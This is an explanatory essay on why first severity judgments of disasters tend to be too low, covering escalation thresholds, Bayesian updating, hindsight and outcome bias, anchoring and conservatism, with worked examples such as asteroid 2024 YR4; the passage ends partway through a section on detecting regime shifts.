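# Why First Judgments of Severity Are Often Too Low: Cognitive and Organizational Mechanisms

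## What a severity judgment is and when a low one is an error

A severity judgment is an estimate of how much harm an event is doing or will do, made while the event is still unfolding. Many such judgments about fires, floods, industrial accidents and epidemics have proved far too low, and researchers in psychology, sociology and engineering have proposed several explanations. Some concern individual thinking, such as the influence of the first number a person hears. Others concern organizations, where a warning can be weakened before it reaches the people who could act on it. AI developers now face the same problem when a system does something nobody intended and nobody can tell at first how serious it is. Testing any of these explanations requires a way to distinguish a mistaken low estimate from a reasonable one that turned out to be too low.

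Suppose one pressure alarm sounds on a tank at a chemical plant at three in the morning, while every other instrument on the tank reads normal. The duty officer must enter a severity rating in the log. That rating is the first estimate, the earliest severity judgment that anyone records or acts on. The officer can also wake the plant manager. That would be an escalation, which means passing an event to people with more authority or moving it to a higher severity class.

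### Most likely harm, average harm and the decision to escalate

Suppose that 90% of such alarms come from a faulty sensor and do no harm, 9% come from a leaking valve that costs $10,000, and 1% precede a rupture that costs $10 million. The most likely loss is zero, but the average loss is $100,900, of which $100,000 comes from the rupture. An officer who writes "probably a bad sensor" and an officer who writes "expected loss about $100,000" may hold the same beliefs. Neither entry is enough to decide whether to wake the manager, because that also depends on how disruptive a needless call would be and how much harm the manager could still prevent. If the log has one box for severity, a later reader can easily mistake a remark about the most likely outcome for a judgment of the overall risk.

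Forest fire sizes are skewed in the same way. *Obstacles to Clear Thinking about Natural Disasters* (Berger, Kousky and Zeckhauser, 2008) cites Yellowstone National Park's figure that 94% of fires there never burn more than 100 acres. Yet in 1988, seven fires accounted for 95% of the 1.2 million acres that burned in and around the park, an average of roughly 160,000 acres each. A ranger who predicts that a new fire will stay under 100 acres will usually be right, but will miss the few large fires that burn most of the acreage.

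According to Berger and colleagues, fire ecologists of the time gave a million-acre fire no probability. No single fire in the area had passed 25,000 acres in nearly a century, and the main study of older fires covered only 300,000 acres, too small an area to hold the traces of a million-acre fire. This was a deeper problem than a low best guess, because omitting a possible outcome makes the average wrong however carefully the judge weighs the others.

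### How evidence should move the estimate

The officer's 1% comes from the record of earlier alarms. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to change it as new observations arrive, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. If the officer now smells solvent, and that smell is ten times as probable before a rupture as otherwise, multiplying the odds by ten gives 10 to 99, or about 9%. Another observation of the same strength brings them to 100 to 99, just over 50%. The second multiplication is valid only if the second observation adds information to the first, so readings from two gauges on one damaged cable count as a single observation.

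Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, used a medical case that shows how little a positive signal can be worth. A woman has a 5% chance of a cancer. An X-ray detects 80% of such cancers and gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4. Her odds go from 1 to 19 up to 4 to 19, which is about 17%. She and her physician have agreed to treat at once only if the probability is 20% or more. Even a positive result would leave them below that line, so on these numbers the X-ray is not worth doing. (Silence from a test or a monitor also has a likelihood ratio, one below 1.)

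### The threshold for escalation

A line at 20% looks arbitrary until one writes down the costs on each side. A miss is a serious event that nobody escalates; call its cost C_miss. A false alarm is a harmless event that somebody does escalate, at a cost of C_false. If p is the probability that the event is serious, staying quiet has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and escalating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. The two are equal when

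p = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

and above that value escalation is the cheaper choice. The 20% line in the cancer case therefore fits a miss four times as costly as a needless treatment. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 500, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%. The duty officer's 1% is five times that. "It's probably nothing" is a true statement about the alarm, and the officer should still wake the manager.

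The formula assumes that a timely escalation prevents all of the harm. If it would prevent only half, the effective cost of a miss falls to 250 and the threshold rises to about 0.4%. C_false also has to include more than one lost night's sleep, because false alarms can weaken the response to later warnings. When a miss costs hundreds of times as much as a false alarm, these corrections rarely raise the threshold anywhere near 50%.

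The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide collaboration of observers, uses an explicit threshold of this type, issuing a warning when an asteroid wider than about 10 meters has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. In the formula, a 1% threshold means that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. On 29 January 2025, the asteroid 2024 YR4, between 40 and 90 meters wide, had a 1.3% chance of impact, and IAWN sent a warning to the United Nations. That warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), also put the chance of a safe pass at almost 99%.

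An error matters when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. If an officer puts the chance at 1% when the evidence supports 3%, the mistake is harmless because both figures call for phoning the manager. But if the officer puts it at 0.1% when the evidence supports 1%, the manager won't get a call that the evidence justified.

### Why upward revisions do not prove bias

An upward revision is a later severity judgment that is higher than the first estimate. Accounts of disasters contain many upward revisions, but not all of them show that the first judge was complacent.

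If 1,000 anomalies look exactly alike when they begin and ten turn out to be serious, a perfect judge gives each one a 1% chance of being serious. A researcher who later studies only the ten serious cases finds that every first estimate was 1% and was later revised sharply upward. The researcher never sees the other 990 cases, in which the judge's estimate fell to zero. Real archives have this gap. As Baron and Hershey remark, people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well.

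A second judge, who really is biased, assigns every anomaly a probability of 0.1%. For both judges, the costs are again 1 and 500, and escalating in time prevents the harm.

| | Judge who says 1% | Judge who says 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Revision in each of the 10 serious cases | +99.0 points | +99.9 points |
| Revision in each of the 990 harmless cases | −1.0 point | −0.1 point |
| Average revision over all 1,000 | 0 | +0.9 points |
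| Action at a threshold of 0.2% | escalates all | escalates none |
| Total cost | 990 | 5,000 |

The two judges are almost impossible to tell apart in the ten disasters. Across the full set of cases, they clearly differ, and the biased judge's policy costs five times as much. The average revision across all cases is the one number that separates them, and a study of disasters alone would miss it.

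The proper test of bias is whether a judge's revisions average zero and could not have been predicted from what the judge already knew. Revisions can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose that a second sensor also flickered in 50 of the 1,000 anomalies, and that those 50 included eight of the ten serious cases. An anomaly with a flicker then has a 16% chance of being serious, and one without has about a 0.2% chance. A judge who saw the flicker and still gave every anomaly 1% would have an average revision of zero overall but +15 points in the flicker group. Those 50 low estimates would be errors because the judge had the information to avoid them. They would not be errors if the flicker came to light only in the investigation.

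Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the same property to show that someone who follows Bayes' rule can go from 5% to 100% only 5% of the time. More generally, an unbiased probability has at most one chance in k of ever reaching k times its present value. One large rise is therefore weak evidence that a judge is biased, but such rises in half of all cases are strong evidence.

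The record of the asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how easily one can misread a sequence of revisions. Its rating on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 for no hazard to 10 for global catastrophe, rose from 0 to 1 on 29 December 2024 and reached 3 on 27 January (Farnocchia, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, 2025). The impact probability was 1.2% that day and 3.1% on 18 February. Five days later it was 0.004%, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025). A researcher who stopped collecting data on 18 February would have seen a first rating of zero followed by seven weeks of upward revision, and could have taken this as evidence of complacency.

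Richard Moissl of the European Space Agency (ESA) told CBS News that the rise occurred because better measurements shrank the region where the asteroid might pass, and Earth, still inside it, took up a larger share. The rise did not mean that anyone had been complacent earlier. After further measurements, the region no longer included Earth.

Astronomers had partly foreseen this path. Paul Chodas, who directs NASA's center for near-Earth objects, had said that the probability would probably rise and then at some point drop rapidly to zero (GBH, 2025). ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) likewise describes an early rise followed by a sudden fall as a well-understood pattern. An unbiased estimate can follow this pattern, because the test concerns the average revision, which can differ from the most common direction. Suppose the next measurement will either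 raise the probability from 1.3% to 1.5% or cut it to zero. If the rise happens 13 times in 15, the average stays at 1.3%, even though a rise is much more likely than a fall. A long climb is less likely, since an unbiased estimate can go from 1% to 3% at most one time in three. Tim Spahr, who manages IAWN, told GBH that the climb left him "a little surprised, but also not shocked", which is about right for those odds.

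People's actual forecasts do not always pass such tests, and they can fail by changing too much. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p). For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The perfect judge of the 1,000 anomalies starts with an uncertainty of 0.0099 on each, and the average squared revision is also 0.0099. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the measure to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical questions from 2011 to 2014, they found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty warranted. This counts against any simple theory that people always revise too little, but it leaves open whether they underrate danger. A habit of starting too low would show up as a drift toward one particular outcome, which Augenblick and Rabin concede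 other tests are better at catching. Detecting that drift requires averaging all revisions, with upward ones counted as positive and downward ones as negative, over a log that includes the anomalies that came to nothing.

### What knowing the outcome does to the critic

Without such a log, people ask how serious the event should have looked at the time. But they already know the outcome, and experiments since the 1970s have shown that this knowledge tends to make people overestimate how predictable the outcome was.

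In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students accounts of about 150 words each, describing events they were unlikely to know: a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two cases of psychotherapy. Each account had four possible endings. One group read the account alone. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which ending had happened, and for three of those groups the sentence was false. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the account. In all 24 comparisons, an ending looked more probable to students who believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, compared with 57.2% for those who had read that the British won.

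In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they had not known the ending. The reported ending still gained 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and the gain was 8.7 points. The students in these experiments could not set their knowledge aside when asked, and they assumed that other people would have seen what they now saw.

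The students also judged the evidence differently depending on which outcome they believed. One sentence in the Gurka account said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of Pearl Harbor that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but full of conflicting meanings before it.

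Fischhoff also expressed the effect as a likelihood ratio. Learning that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the increase was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand. A doubling can be enough to make a sound decision look like a blunder. In the cancer case, a positive X-ray gives odds of 4 to 19, or 17%, and the physician rightly waits because this is below the agreed threshold of 20%. A critic who knows that the cancer was there, and who doubles the odds without noticing, gets 8 to 19, or 30%, which is well above the threshold.

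*Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of the open-science group FORRT's public list of repeat studies, has three entries for Fischhoff's paper. Chen and colleagues (2021) reproduced the second experiment with 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Two later attempts failed, including *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), which found an effect of only 0.12 among 431 Brazilian participants. The short-vignette version of the experiment looks less dependable than its fame suggests, but the wider phenomenon has more support. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reviews studies that found it in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings. He adds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might reduce it.

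Some of the shift may be a by-product of learning. In 2023, Groß and colleagues found that people who misremembered their old estimates also made better estimates for new cases. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* repeats that work in a new form. Learning from an accident is good, but a critic is wrong to assume that the duty officer already knew what the accident later taught.

Hindsight bias distorts a critic's estimate of how probable an outcome was, whereas outcome bias can operate even when that probability is fixed and known. Baron and Hershey asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of patients. The students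 gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although in both versions they knew the 8% risk and had the same facts as the physician. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards thought that the outcome should not count, but those seven also showed the bias.

Baron and Hershey's sample of twenty students was very small. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. They found a larger gap, with the decision rated 1.81 after success and 0.45 after death. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, so most people today may believe that they should, a principle Baron and Hershey's students rejected. Even those 44 rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after death (0.96).

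Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes reasonable. If a critic cannot find out what the officer knew, a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision, as Baron and Hershey note. Among the 1,000 anomalies, the judge who escalates everything has no disasters and the judge who escalates nothing has ten, so a disaster is a good reason to look for a missed escalation. In one of Baron and Hershey's experiments, though, the outcome was misleading. Students imagined a partner who bet for both of them on drawing a red card, first from a deck of unknown make-up and then from an ordinary one. Drawing black from the unknown deck gave the partner a reason to switch decks, and drawing red gave a reason to stay. The partner switched in both cases, so the one who had lost made the better choice. After the winning draws, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose for them again and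 one became less willing. After the losing draws, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

The case of the worthless X-ray produced the harshest verdicts. On a scale from −30 to 30, a physician who ordered the X-ray, got a negative result and did not treat received an average rating of 16.8 if the woman proved healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer. A physician who correctly skipped the X-ray received an average of −1.0 if she was healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer.

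## Anchoring on the first figure

If a full log shows that a judge's severity judgments drift upward on average, one possible reason the early ones are too low is the first number the judge heard. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which a starting value, the anchor, pulls later estimates toward itself.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known demonstration of anchoring. The researchers spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. Each subject said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. When the wheel gave 10, the median estimate was 25%. When it gave 65, the median was 45%. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

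The anchoring index expresses the strength of the pull as one number:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that people ignored the anchor, and an index of 1 means that their answers moved as far as the anchor did. For the wheel, the index is 20/55, or 0.36. The subjects behaved as if they gave the wheel 36% of the weight and their own view the other 64%. On that reading, their own view was about 34%, which the low number lowered to 25% and the high number raised to 45%.

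The index compares two anchored groups, so finding out which anchor shifted estimates more requires a third group with no anchor. Jacowitz and Kahneman used such a group in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). They set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of its estimates, so that both were equally extreme relative to unanchored guesses.

The psychologist Scott Plous also included an unanchored group when he surveyed people on a question much closer to a severity judgment, the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes the surveys, which covered more than 2,000 people between January 1985 and May 1987. Some people first had to say whether the chance was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90% (99% in one version). Those asked about 1% gave lower estimates than the unanchored group,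 and those asked about 90% gave higher ones. The effect did not seem to depend on how much people knew about nuclear issues or how worried they were.

### Why the first number sticks

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people adjust from the anchor, but not far enough. Epley and Gilovich (2006) proposed that people fall short because they stop at the first value that seems plausible. Someone asked for the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, know that this is too warm, and work downward. If anything between −10°C and −40°C seems possible, the answer will be close to −10°C, although the middle of the range is −25°C. This account predicts that anchors matter most when people are very unsure, because the plausible range is then wide and its near edge is far from the middle.

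Strack and Mussweiler (1997) attributed anchoring to selective recall. A person deciding whether the African share is above or below 65% considers whether it could be 65%, which brings to mind facts that fit, such as how many countries Africa has. Those facts are still fresh when the person makes the estimate. Mussweiler and Strack reported four supporting studies in *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999). On their account, extra time would not help much by itself, but thinking of facts that contradict the anchor would.

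Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) argued that people stop adjusting early because thinking takes time. Each further step improves the answer a little, and a sensible person stops when the next improvement no longer justifies the delay. Anchoring should therefore be stronger when delay is more harmful and weaker when errors are more harmful. In an emergency both are harmful, so the account does not predict whether a duty officer will be more anchored than a student in a laboratory. It does imply that it is reasonable to accept some anchoring in exchange for a quick answer.

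FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge* lists one attempt to replicate a key result on selective recall, by Harris and colleagues in 2019, and records it as a failure. None of their five experiments found evidence of selective recall. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (Bahník and Strack, 2016) reported support for one prediction of the theory, that the anchor should have no effect if the comparison with it only brings to mind facts that the question itself would have prompted. But Bahník later published evidence against the theory.

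The adjustment accounts have problems too. If people need time to move away from an anchor, those in a hurry should end up closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this prediction in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025), using four studies with 898 participants, and found no effect of time. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either half or twice the true length. The high hints raised estimates by an average of 1,567 kilometers, but a two-minute limit made no significant difference.

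That test had two weaknesses. People with a time limit took a median of 124 seconds, against 266 for the others, but reported feeling hardly any more rushed. Röseler and colleagues also offered no reward for accuracy in any of the four studies, so they did not vary the cost of an error, which is half of the time-cost account. Lieder and colleagues had found stronger anchoring when time was costly, although Röseler and colleagues question whether that unusual task measured anchoring at all. The mechanism remains unsettled. Still, there is little reason to expect that a few more minutes of thought will remove the first figure's influence on an estimate.

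### Experts and replications

Listing prices influence even estate agents, who value houses for a living. Plous describes an experiment by Northcraft and Neale (1987) in which agents in Tucson spent 20 minutes in a house that appraisers had valued at $135,000. Every agent received the same ten-page packet of information, except for the listing price. At a listing price of $119,900, the agents' average appraisal was $114,204, and at $149,900 it was $128,754, which gives an anchoring index of just under 0.5. Most of the gap came from the lowest listing price, since the average appraisals at the other three ($129,900, $139,900 and $149,900) were all between $125,000 and $129,000. Only one agent in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations.

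Anchoring can affect legal experts even when the first number carries no information. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had them sentence a defendant after hearing a sentencing demand determined by a throw of dice, and the demand shifted the sentence.

The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers 2,601 measured effects and finds a large average gap between estimates, 0.83 standard deviations. The gap remains large after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. The results vary far more between studies than chance would explain, and the effect is weaker or absent when the number is random, when people have an incentive to be accurate, or when they merely see the number in passing. The finding on incentives appears to conflict with Tversky and Kahneman's report that payments made no difference. *Anchoring in economics* (Li, Maniadis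 and Sedikides, 2021) combined 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell things and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early experiments.

In an emergency, a stray number on a control-room screen is unlikely to do much harm. A number that somebody offers as an answer, as in "it's about twenty barrels, isn't it?", is more worrying. In a well-known 2008 experiment, people gave a football player a better chance of making a big play when his jersey number was 94 than when it was 54. However, *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a review on a blog about replication, concludes that such effects of numbers seen in passing are not real, and a published meta-analysis by Shanks and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion.

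An organization has no dependable way to identify people who resist anchors, so it cannot count on putting them in charge of first estimates. Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that existing measures of a person's susceptibility are too unreliable to use.

### Crisis responders and hurricane warnings

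Paulus, de Vries and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of cognitive bias on crisis decision-making*, tested anchoring on people who deal with real crises. Between March and June 2021, participants estimated the average amount that the United Nations had allocated to individual countries for the COVID-19 pandemic. The low anchor was $60,000 and the high anchor was $58 million, the smallest and largest amounts any country received.

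| Group | Participants | Mean estimate after low anchor | Mean estimate after high anchor | Anchoring index (from means) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 309 | $30.32 million | $87.66 million | 0.99 |
| Government and non-profit workers | 39 | $11.42 million | $86.1 million | 1.29 |
| Crisis experts | 19 | $11.42 million | $17.96 million | 0.11 |

The table exaggerates the contrast between the experts, who look much less anchored, and the other groups. Two of the means exceed $58 million, so some guesses must have been above that amount, and a few enormous ones probably inflated the means. Paulus and colleagues used a test that gives such guesses less influence, and it showed no reliable difference between the groups in the strength of anchoring. With only 19 experts, though, a real difference would have been hard to detect. The table also gives the same figure, $11.42 million,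 for two of the groups, which may be a misprint. The experiment does show a statistically significant anchoring effect among people with an average of more than ten years in crisis work, but they were estimating budgets rather than judging severity.

Joy Losee and colleagues studied severity more directly in *Weather warning uncertainty* (2017), using hurricane warnings. Participants watched a series of warnings about one approaching storm, with Category 1 and Category 5 warnings (the bottom and top of the hurricane scale) in different positions. People who saw a Category 5 warning anywhere in the series generally overestimated the threat, even when later warnings had downgraded the storm, though the size of the effect depended on which judgment they were making. When a series opened with Category 1, the highest warning had more influence than the first, so the first figure does not always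 dominate.

Some of this may have been prudence. A storm that has reached Category 5 once might do so again, and someone in its path has good reason to fear underestimating it more than overestimating it.

*Is Anchoring on Estimates of Severity an Adaptive Heuristic?* (Losee, 2014) describes an earlier experiment by Joslyn and colleagues (2011) that suggests a similar preference for the severe figure. Participants forecast the next day's wind speed and decided whether to issue an advisory. Some received only the expected speed of 15 knots, while others also learned of a 10% chance that it would exceed 27 knots. The second group gave higher estimates and issued more advisories. Adding a 10% chance of less than 3 knots did not produce a comparable decrease. When people had to decide whether to treat roads for ice, they responded to the lower figure, a 10% chance of a colder night, because cold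 was the danger.

### Why first figures in emergencies tend to be low

Anchoring can pull estimates up or down. The wheel of fortune raised answers as readily as it lowered them, and hurricane warnings pulled estimates mostly upward. Jacowitz and Kahneman found that high anchors have more effect than low ones. If anchoring keeps severity judgments too low, it is because the starting figures are low, and anchoring does not explain why they are.

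First figures are often too low partly because many come from an unfinished count. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. Those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median answer of 512, and those who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The right answer is 40,320. Students probably multiplied the first few numbers, which gives a product far below the total, and extrapolated from there. An early casualty figure has the same defect because it covers only the people rescuers have reached.

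Growth makes the shortfall worse. Plous asked readers how thick a sheet of paper would be after 100 folds. People rarely guess more than a few meters, but the answer is about 1.27 × 10²³ kilometers, because every fold doubles the thickness. The same mistake can matter even when a disaster grows far less. Suppose doctors have confirmed ten cases of a new infection, infections double every day, and confirming a case takes four days. About 160 people are already infected. An official who calculates this correctly, but then gives the confirmed count the same 36% weight that Tversky and Kahneman's subjects gave the number on the wheel, will estimate 106.

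Low figures can also come from looking at one possible failure at a time. If a plant has 100 essential components, each with an independent 1% chance of failing this year, the chance that at least one fails is 63%. Someone who starts from the 1% is unlikely to raise the estimate that far. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Bar-Hillel in which most people preferred a bet with a 50% chance of drawing a red marble to one with a 52% chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven tries, each with a 10% chance of success. They reasoned that people start from the 10% and adjust too little, and that people underestimate the risk of failure in complex systems such as nuclear reactors for the same reason.

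Past experience also gives people a low starting point. If 90% of pressure alarms come from faulty sensors, the obvious first entry for a new alarm is "bad sensor, no harm." Similarly, extending last year's rate of AI progress gives an ordinary starting figure for the next model. Such a figure can be the best guess available at first and still cause trouble if people keep treating it as the center of the range after the situation has changed. None of the experiments with blackboard sums and marbles followed a disaster as it unfolded, so applying their results to real emergencies is an inference. If it holds, good records should show that early estimates run low mainly where they rest on incomplete counts, growing quantities or single components, and much less where the first report describes the worst case.

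### When an early estimate deserves weight

The right weight for a number from a wheel of fortune is zero. For an engineer's early estimate it usually is not. Suppose that two estimates are both unbiased and their errors are independent. The most accurate way to combine them gives the first a weight of

v_new / (v_first + v_new)

where v is the average squared error of each estimate. If the first estimate is typically off by twice as much as the new one, its squared error is four times as large, and it should get a weight of 1/5, or 20%. If the two are equally accurate, it should get half. An anchoring index of 0.36 would be too high in the first case and too low in the second. Moving too little on good new evidence is a different error, known as conservatism, and it can occur without any anchor.

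The formula fails when the new estimate already incorporates the old one. In the first of Losee's two small experiments, students acting as party planners saw two forecasts for Friday, one made early in the week and one made later. They based their judgments on the later forecast, which was sound, because a forecaster with fresh data has already used the useful information in the old one. In the second experiment, the students instead saw the actual weather on Monday and Wednesday, and they relied on Wednesday's. Losee calls this irrational because Wednesday's weather is not informative about Friday's. That seems too strict, as weather often persists for a few days.

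This distinction changes how much some famous studies prove. A listing price normally reflects what a seller and an agent know about a house, so the Tucson agents had some reason to move toward it. Northcraft and Neale showed that the price influenced the agents and that few admitted it, but they did not show that the agents should have ignored it. The weaker effects of random numbers in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also suggest that much of the anchoring in other studies comes from people treating the number as information. That cannot explain all anchoring, however. Plous cites experiments by Quattrone and colleagues (1984) in which absurd anchors worked as well as plausible ones, including a question about whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees.

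When judging severity, it helps to know where the first figure came from. "Three people affected" deserves weight if someone searched the whole building, but very little if it counts only the people who have phoned so far.

### Considering the opposite

Plous writes that people who are aware of an anchor are usually still influenced by it, and he recommends imagining an equally extreme value in the other direction. He also warns that a worst-case scenario can itself become an anchor. An officer who tries to correct "three people affected" by imagining three thousand may end up with an estimate that is too high.

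A related instruction, "consider the opposite", asks people to give reasons why the anchor is wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested it on experts in a real-world setting in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000). Experts who listed arguments against the number they had heard were less influenced by it than those who didn't. A second study found that the effects of the anchor and of the counterarguments were additive, which suggests that counterarguments offset the anchor's effect but do not prevent it. The psychologists derived the instruction from the selective-recall theory, but it may work even if that theory is wrong, because reasons why a figure is too low are useful however the figure gained its influence.

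*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also associates various debiasing instructions with smaller anchoring effects. Paulus and colleagues suggest "consider the opposite" for crisis responders because it takes little time, but they did not test it on their own participants. Mussweiler and colleagues told participants what to argue against and did not test whether people could learn the general habit. A duty officer would first have to notice that the figure in the log should be questioned.

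## Updating too little as evidence builds

Conservatism means revising an estimate too little in response to good new evidence. It can make an estimate lag behind the facts even when nobody has heard a misleading first number. Psychologists have mostly studied it with bags of colored chips, where researchers can calculate the correct answer.

The best-known example is in Ward Edwards's *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968, republished 2013). One bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. People typically estimate a 70% to 80% probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

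The correct answer is about 97%. A red chip has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a blue chip 3/7, so each blue chip cancels one red. That leaves four red chips, which multiply the even starting odds by (7/3)⁴, giving about 29.6 to 1.

A single red chip would justify an answer of 70%. People who say 70% after twelve draws have treated four surplus red chips as if they were one, and people who say 80% have treated them as about 1.6. This fits Edwards's rule of thumb that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should.

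In an emergency, conservatism causes delay. Suppose the duty officer at the chemical plant puts the chance of a certain kind of leak at 1 in 10,000 and should call the manager once it reaches 0.2%. Every hour the officer gets an independent reading that is five times as probable with a leak as without one. Two readings raise the probability to 0.25%, which is above the threshold. If the officer takes three readings to raise the odds as much as one reading should, the officer needs six readings and calls the manager four hours late.

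### Why people revise too little

Edwards mainly blamed the way people combine evidence. In his view, people understand how strongly each chip supports a hypothesis but cannot combine the evidence from twelve chips. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, reviewed several experiments that support this view, in settings from simulated military intelligence to medical diagnosis. Participants estimated likelihood ratios for the evidence and also gave their own overall odds or probabilities. When the researchers combined the estimated ratios using Bayes' rule, the results were closer to the correct answers than the participants' overall estimates were.

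A survey in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2026) shows how badly people can combine even two pieces of evidence. It describes a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have. Of the babies who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on test B, 20% do. The tests err independently, and one baby tests positive on both. The positive result on test A alone would raise the odds that the baby has the trait from 1:99 to 7:3, a likelihood ratio of 231. The result on test B alone would raise them to 1:4, a ratio of about 25. Together, the two results raise the odds to about 58:1, a 98% probability that the baby has the trait.

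Piccione and Rubinstein put three versions of this problem to 281 students, describing the trait as very rare instead of giving the 1%. Only 1% to 3% of the students in each version answered correctly, and only about a fifth answered above the higher of the two test figures. In the version with 70% and 20%, a fifth of the students answered 45%, the average of the two. For them, a second positive test made the trait look less likely than test A alone had. A manager who averages warnings like this will become calmer when a weak warning follows a strong one. However, the students got no reward for accuracy, and the problem is harder than the one with chips because they had to work back from the test figures to the likelihood ratios.

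Other psychologists thought people misjudge the evidence before they combine it. In several experiments that Du Charme reviewed, people expected samples to vary more than they do, which would make eight red chips out of twelve seem like weaker evidence. Edwards objected that these experimenters had asked about whole samples, so people could still have made their mistake when combining the chips.

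People may also distrust the set-up. Someone who suspects that the bags are actually 60/40 should use a ratio of 1.5 for each surplus red chip, which gives odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, and an answer of 84%. Du Charme cites experiments in which people seemed to assume that the data came from a different source than the real one. That assumption is wrong when the experimenter has described the bags truthfully, but similar distrust can be sensible in a control room, where sensors drift.

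Du Charme's explanation was that people process the evidence well but avoid giving extreme answers. In his experiments, people revised their odds correctly as long as the answer stayed roughly between 1 to 10 and 10 to 1, but revised them too little beyond that range. The range moved when he changed the starting odds, so a simple dislike of numbers near 0% or 100% cannot be the whole explanation. A limit of 10 to 1 also cannot fully explain the answers to Edwards's problem, because people could have said 91% without exceeding it.

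The best-supported of these explanations is that people combine evidence badly. Du Charme noted that people revise almost correctly after the first item in a series and make errors with later items. The starting odds in those experiments were even, so the first item required no real combining. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (2022) found that individuals varied substantially in how conservative they were, so the mix of causes may also differ from person to person.

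### When the situation may have changed

The bag in Edwards's problem stays the same, but in an emergency, a situation that really was safe an hour ago may have become dangerous. An engineer asking whether a pump has begun to fail has to allow for such a change, as does an analyst asking whether AI progress has sped up.

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested how well people judge whether a change has happened. A computer drew balls from a mostly red bin, but before each draw it might switch permanently to a mostly blue one. The chance of a switch was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% per draw, and the bins were split 60/40, 75/25 or 90/10. Forty participants saw these numbers throughout. After each of ten draws, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more for accurate answers.

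In this game, the probability of a switch after a blue ball depends on how likely a switch was beforehand and how the bins are split. If the chance of a switch is 20% and the bins are split 90/10, a blue ball on the first draw raises the probability of a switch to 69% (odds of 1/4 × 9). If the chance is 2% and the bins are split 60/40, the probability rises only to 3% (odds of 1/49 × 1.5).

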